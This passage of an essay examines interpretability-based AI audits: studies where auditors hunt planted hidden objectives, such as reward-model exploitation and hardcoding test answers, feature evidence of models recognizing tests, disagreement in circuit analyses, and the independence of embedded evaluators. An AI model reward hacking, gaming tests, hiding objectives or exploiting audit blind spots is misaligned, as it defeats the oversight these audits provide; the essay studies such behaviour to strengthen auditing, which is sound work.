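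A study of readers also can't establish that an explanation is true. Every participant might have understood the statement that CK's credit standing was very good. Only someone with access to the system and its records, whether an official, a court's expert or an auditor, could discover that it didn't match the actual assessment. A company that tests only for comprehension could get excellent results with a simple explanation unrelated to its model.

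Finally, people who understand a text may still not act on it. The FDA warns that label comprehension studies don't predict how consumers will use a drug, so that needs a separate study. Similarly, people may understand why a company refused them and still not object, because they expect to lose or the contract isn't worth the trouble. CK's dispute over €10 a month was already before a federal court in 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled. To find out whether explanations help people defend themselves, researchers would have to follow those who receive them and count how many contest the decision and how many succeed.

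## Whose understanding an AI audit relies on

An applicant who wants to know whether a refusal letter describes the model correctly depends on someone with access to the model, such as an auditor. If the auditor uses interpretability evidence, everyone who acts on the audit also depends on how well the auditor understood that evidence.

### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover an objective they hadn't been told about. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second program that scores answers and makes systematic errors. The researchers trained a chatbot to give answers it believed a reward model would score highly, even when the high score would be an error. Four teams then looked for worrying behavior and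 its cause, without knowing the chatbot's objective or how the researchers had trained it.

Three teams with access to the chatbot's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth team, which could only send it messages, did not. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoder features, behavioral tests and searches of the training data, so features could provide leads to follow up in other ways. But because all three teams had both the internals and the training data, the result can't show how much the features contributed.

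This exercise measured the auditors' understanding, because their conclusions were either right or wrong. It is hard to repeat, since people who know the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and gave the agent different tools for finding the behaviors. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is more generous than a real audit could be.

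Features gave the agent little benefit overall, but they helped a lot with one model, which was skeptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without features and in 8 of 16 with them. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had led the agent to ask the model about AI policy.

With another model, the agent failed to follow up a good lead. This model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. One feature that came up, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, was closely related to this behavior, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

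### From a label to a decision

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published with the model, shows how a feature can become evidence. The company's researchers looked for features that became more active in test scenarios as training progressed. Some seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was getting better at recognizing artificial tests. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often.

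Several people have to understand such a feature correctly before anyone can act on it:

1. Someone, often a language model, reads passages that activate the feature and writes a label.
2. A researcher decides what the label implies about the model.
3. The writer of a report condenses the researcher's interpretation into a sentence or two.
4. A company, a regulator or a member of the public uses the report to decide whether to release, restrict or trust the model.

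Suppose the passages are about phishing emails, counterfeit watches and staged photographs. A researcher given the label "fake or suspicious content" might conclude that the model has learned to recognize tests, but given the label "fraud", the same researcher might reach the more reassuring conclusion that it has become more alert to scams. Suppressing the feature would show that it affects behavior, but might not settle which interpretation is right. A regulator who reads only the researcher's conclusion can't know that another label would have suggested a different one.

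Some evidence never reaches the auditor. In *AuditBench*, a language model first checked whether the features active at each point in a text had a common theme, and the software discarded the points where they did not. This removes a lot of noise but could also remove a theme the language model didn't recognize.

The final summary of an audit may contain very little detail. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". It briefly cites recent incidents during cybersecurity tests as the reason and refers to a separate risk report. A busy official needs this brevity, but can't judge from the summary alone whether other experts would have chosen the same rating.

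Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, interpreted its features and wrote its system card. The company doesn't publish the model's internals, so outsiders can't check the interpretation without Anthropic's permission.

Even auditors who get that permission may not be able to share what they see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment concerned the speed of AI research, not features. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about how to interpret it.

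### Would a second auditor reach the same conclusion?

No published study seems to have given several human teams the same interpretability evidence and compared their audit reports. The hidden-objective study had four teams, but it doesn't provide this comparison because one team had much less access than the others.

The 16 runs of *AuditBench* come closer, at least for AI auditors. With features, 8 runs found the bias against AI regulation and 8 missed it, so two runs picked at random would have different outcomes 53% of the time. Without features, only one run found the bias. Two of those runs would have the same outcome 88% of the time, always because both had missed it. Agreement between auditors is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

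*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined a different source of disagreement, the settings an analyst chooses. It applied circuit discovery, a method that looks for which of a model's connections are responsible for a particular behavior, to GPT-2 small. The behavior was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

Mahale combined published options for seven settings, including how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The table shows how often two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements.

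| Comparison | Statements that differed |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Same measure of the effect | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The two most common statements contradicted each other. One attributed the behavior to many components, mostly in the model's early layers (41.1% of combinations), and the other to a few components, mostly in its late layers (28.5%). Even the simplest statement for people affected by a decision, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs. Mahale proposes that companies file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, and the loosest threshold in the study was 80%.

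These figures come from one small, old model and one task. They probably exaggerate how often real analysts would disagree, because analysts don't choose settings at random. If 80% of them used the same default settings, two analysts would both use those settings 64% of the time and get the same result. But that agreement would come from a shared habit, which could be wrong.

Studies suggest that how much human readers agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two researchers agreed more often on whether an explanation was plausible than on how the feature's input related to its effect. Both read the same finished explanation. They might have agreed less if each had written one from the raw passages, which is closer to what auditors do with an unfamiliar feature.

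More readers can improve the diagnosis of features. Kim and colleagues scored their researchers' diagnoses against the reference set on a scale from 0 to 1. Individuals scored 0.37 to 0.41, pairs 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together 0.62. Most of the improvement came from replacing a classifier's guesses with diagnoses made by hand, for a net gain of 158 correct answers. Majority votes added only 9, but they could only affect the 33 features that more than one researcher had diagnosed. This suggests that a second reader helps an auditor with a limited budget mainly by examining more features.

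### More evaluators from the same circles

In late 2026 the two companies gave outsiders much closer access. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Since it can't publish everything, it relies on evaluators to pass on evidence and conclusions to the public. Six METR employees are taking part, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

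A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the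 OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full findings.

Of the four, Goodfire has the task closest to reading features. It will use its own software to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz considers this close to contract work. That may be the best way to fix a model, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

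These organizations also have close ties to the companies and to one another's work. Anthropic has backed Goodfire, the startup discussed in The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire also made the sparse autoencoders used in *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on several studies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

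Even an independent auditor, with no friends or investments in the industry, may have learned interpretability from the same papers as people in it and have the same blind spots. If four auditors each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will. But if noticing it requires reading Tamil and none of them can, adding more auditors who can't read Tamil won't help.

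### When auditors' understanding is enough

There is a good case for leaving audits to technical specialists. Whether a model has a hidden objective doesn't depend on the auditor's nationality. A feature label can be rough as long as it leads to a test of the model's behavior, because a misleading label will then waste the auditor's time but not produce a false conclusion. People without training might misread the evidence, as the health workers in Uttar Pradesh misread the heat maps. Airline passengers don't need to understand how an engineer inspects an aircraft, as long as the engineer is competent and hard for the airline to pressure.

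I find no flaw in this argument for questions such as whether a model cheats on programming tests.

 It works less well when the auditors can't think of the right test.

Suppose a model gives less helpful answers to prospective tenants with certain Indian surnames, and one of its features responds to those names. A labeler in San Francisco labels the feature "Indian surnames". The label scores badly because the feature doesn't respond to most Indian surnames, but the score doesn't show what the names it does respond to have in common. A reader from India might recognize them as common among Dalits, who are ranked lowest in the caste system and still face housing discrimination. After that, any auditor could send the model messages that differ only in the surname and compare the answers.

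Some of the behaviors in *AuditBench* also depend on social judgment. One model flatters users "in a sensible and appropriate way", and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. People in Seoul and San Francisco may draw the line between politeness and flattery differently, and a Polish reader might notice a slant toward Russia that an American would miss. The AI agent made a mistake of this kind when it had summaries directly describing a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but misread them as a tendency to please the user.

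A few local readers can't represent a country, and they may disagree with one another. This matters less when their job is to suggest problems, because it takes only one person to notice something, and a wrong suggestion only leads to one more test. But to claim that a model is harmless in India, the auditors would need readers from many of the groups the model might harm.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, since companies screen the people they give access to. Auditors could partly avoid this problem by writing new passages that activate a feature and showing only those to outside readers. Cost is a weaker objection. Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour for three-hour sessions, so three experts cost $630. No published study seems to have tested whether local readers find problems that specialists miss. An exercise with planted behaviors would be a good way to test this.

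### What an audit report should state about its judges

Some auditors already plan to disclose the conditions they worked under. Transluce will do so using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Readers can learn from such disclosures what the auditors could see, but may not learn who interpreted it.

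Research papers offer partial models for that. Kim and colleagues describe each expert's degree, experience and previous research. Jin and colleagues, in *C²R* (2026), give their annotators' number, place of recruitment and level of English. An audit report that relies on features should include at least the following:

- who or what wrote the labels, and whether the auditors also read the passages behind them
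- how many people interpreted each important feature, with their training, the languages they read and any ties to the company
- whether they worked separately before comparing notes, and how often they agreed on each kind of decision
- which passages they read only in translation
- which other analysis settings they tried, and how many supported the same conclusion
- which behavioral tests confirmed the interpretation
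- which languages and groups of people the conclusion covers, much as in a constraints-on-generality statement

Auditors could describe whose understanding they relied on in a short paragraph. For instance, they might write that two interpretability researchers, both employed by the evaluator, separately read 40 features and agreed on 31. They might add that a language model wrote the labels, and that one researcher read Hindi but neither read Tamil, so the audit draws no conclusion about the audited model's behavior in Tamil. In a team of six, such details could identify individuals, so the report could list languages and training for the team as a whole.
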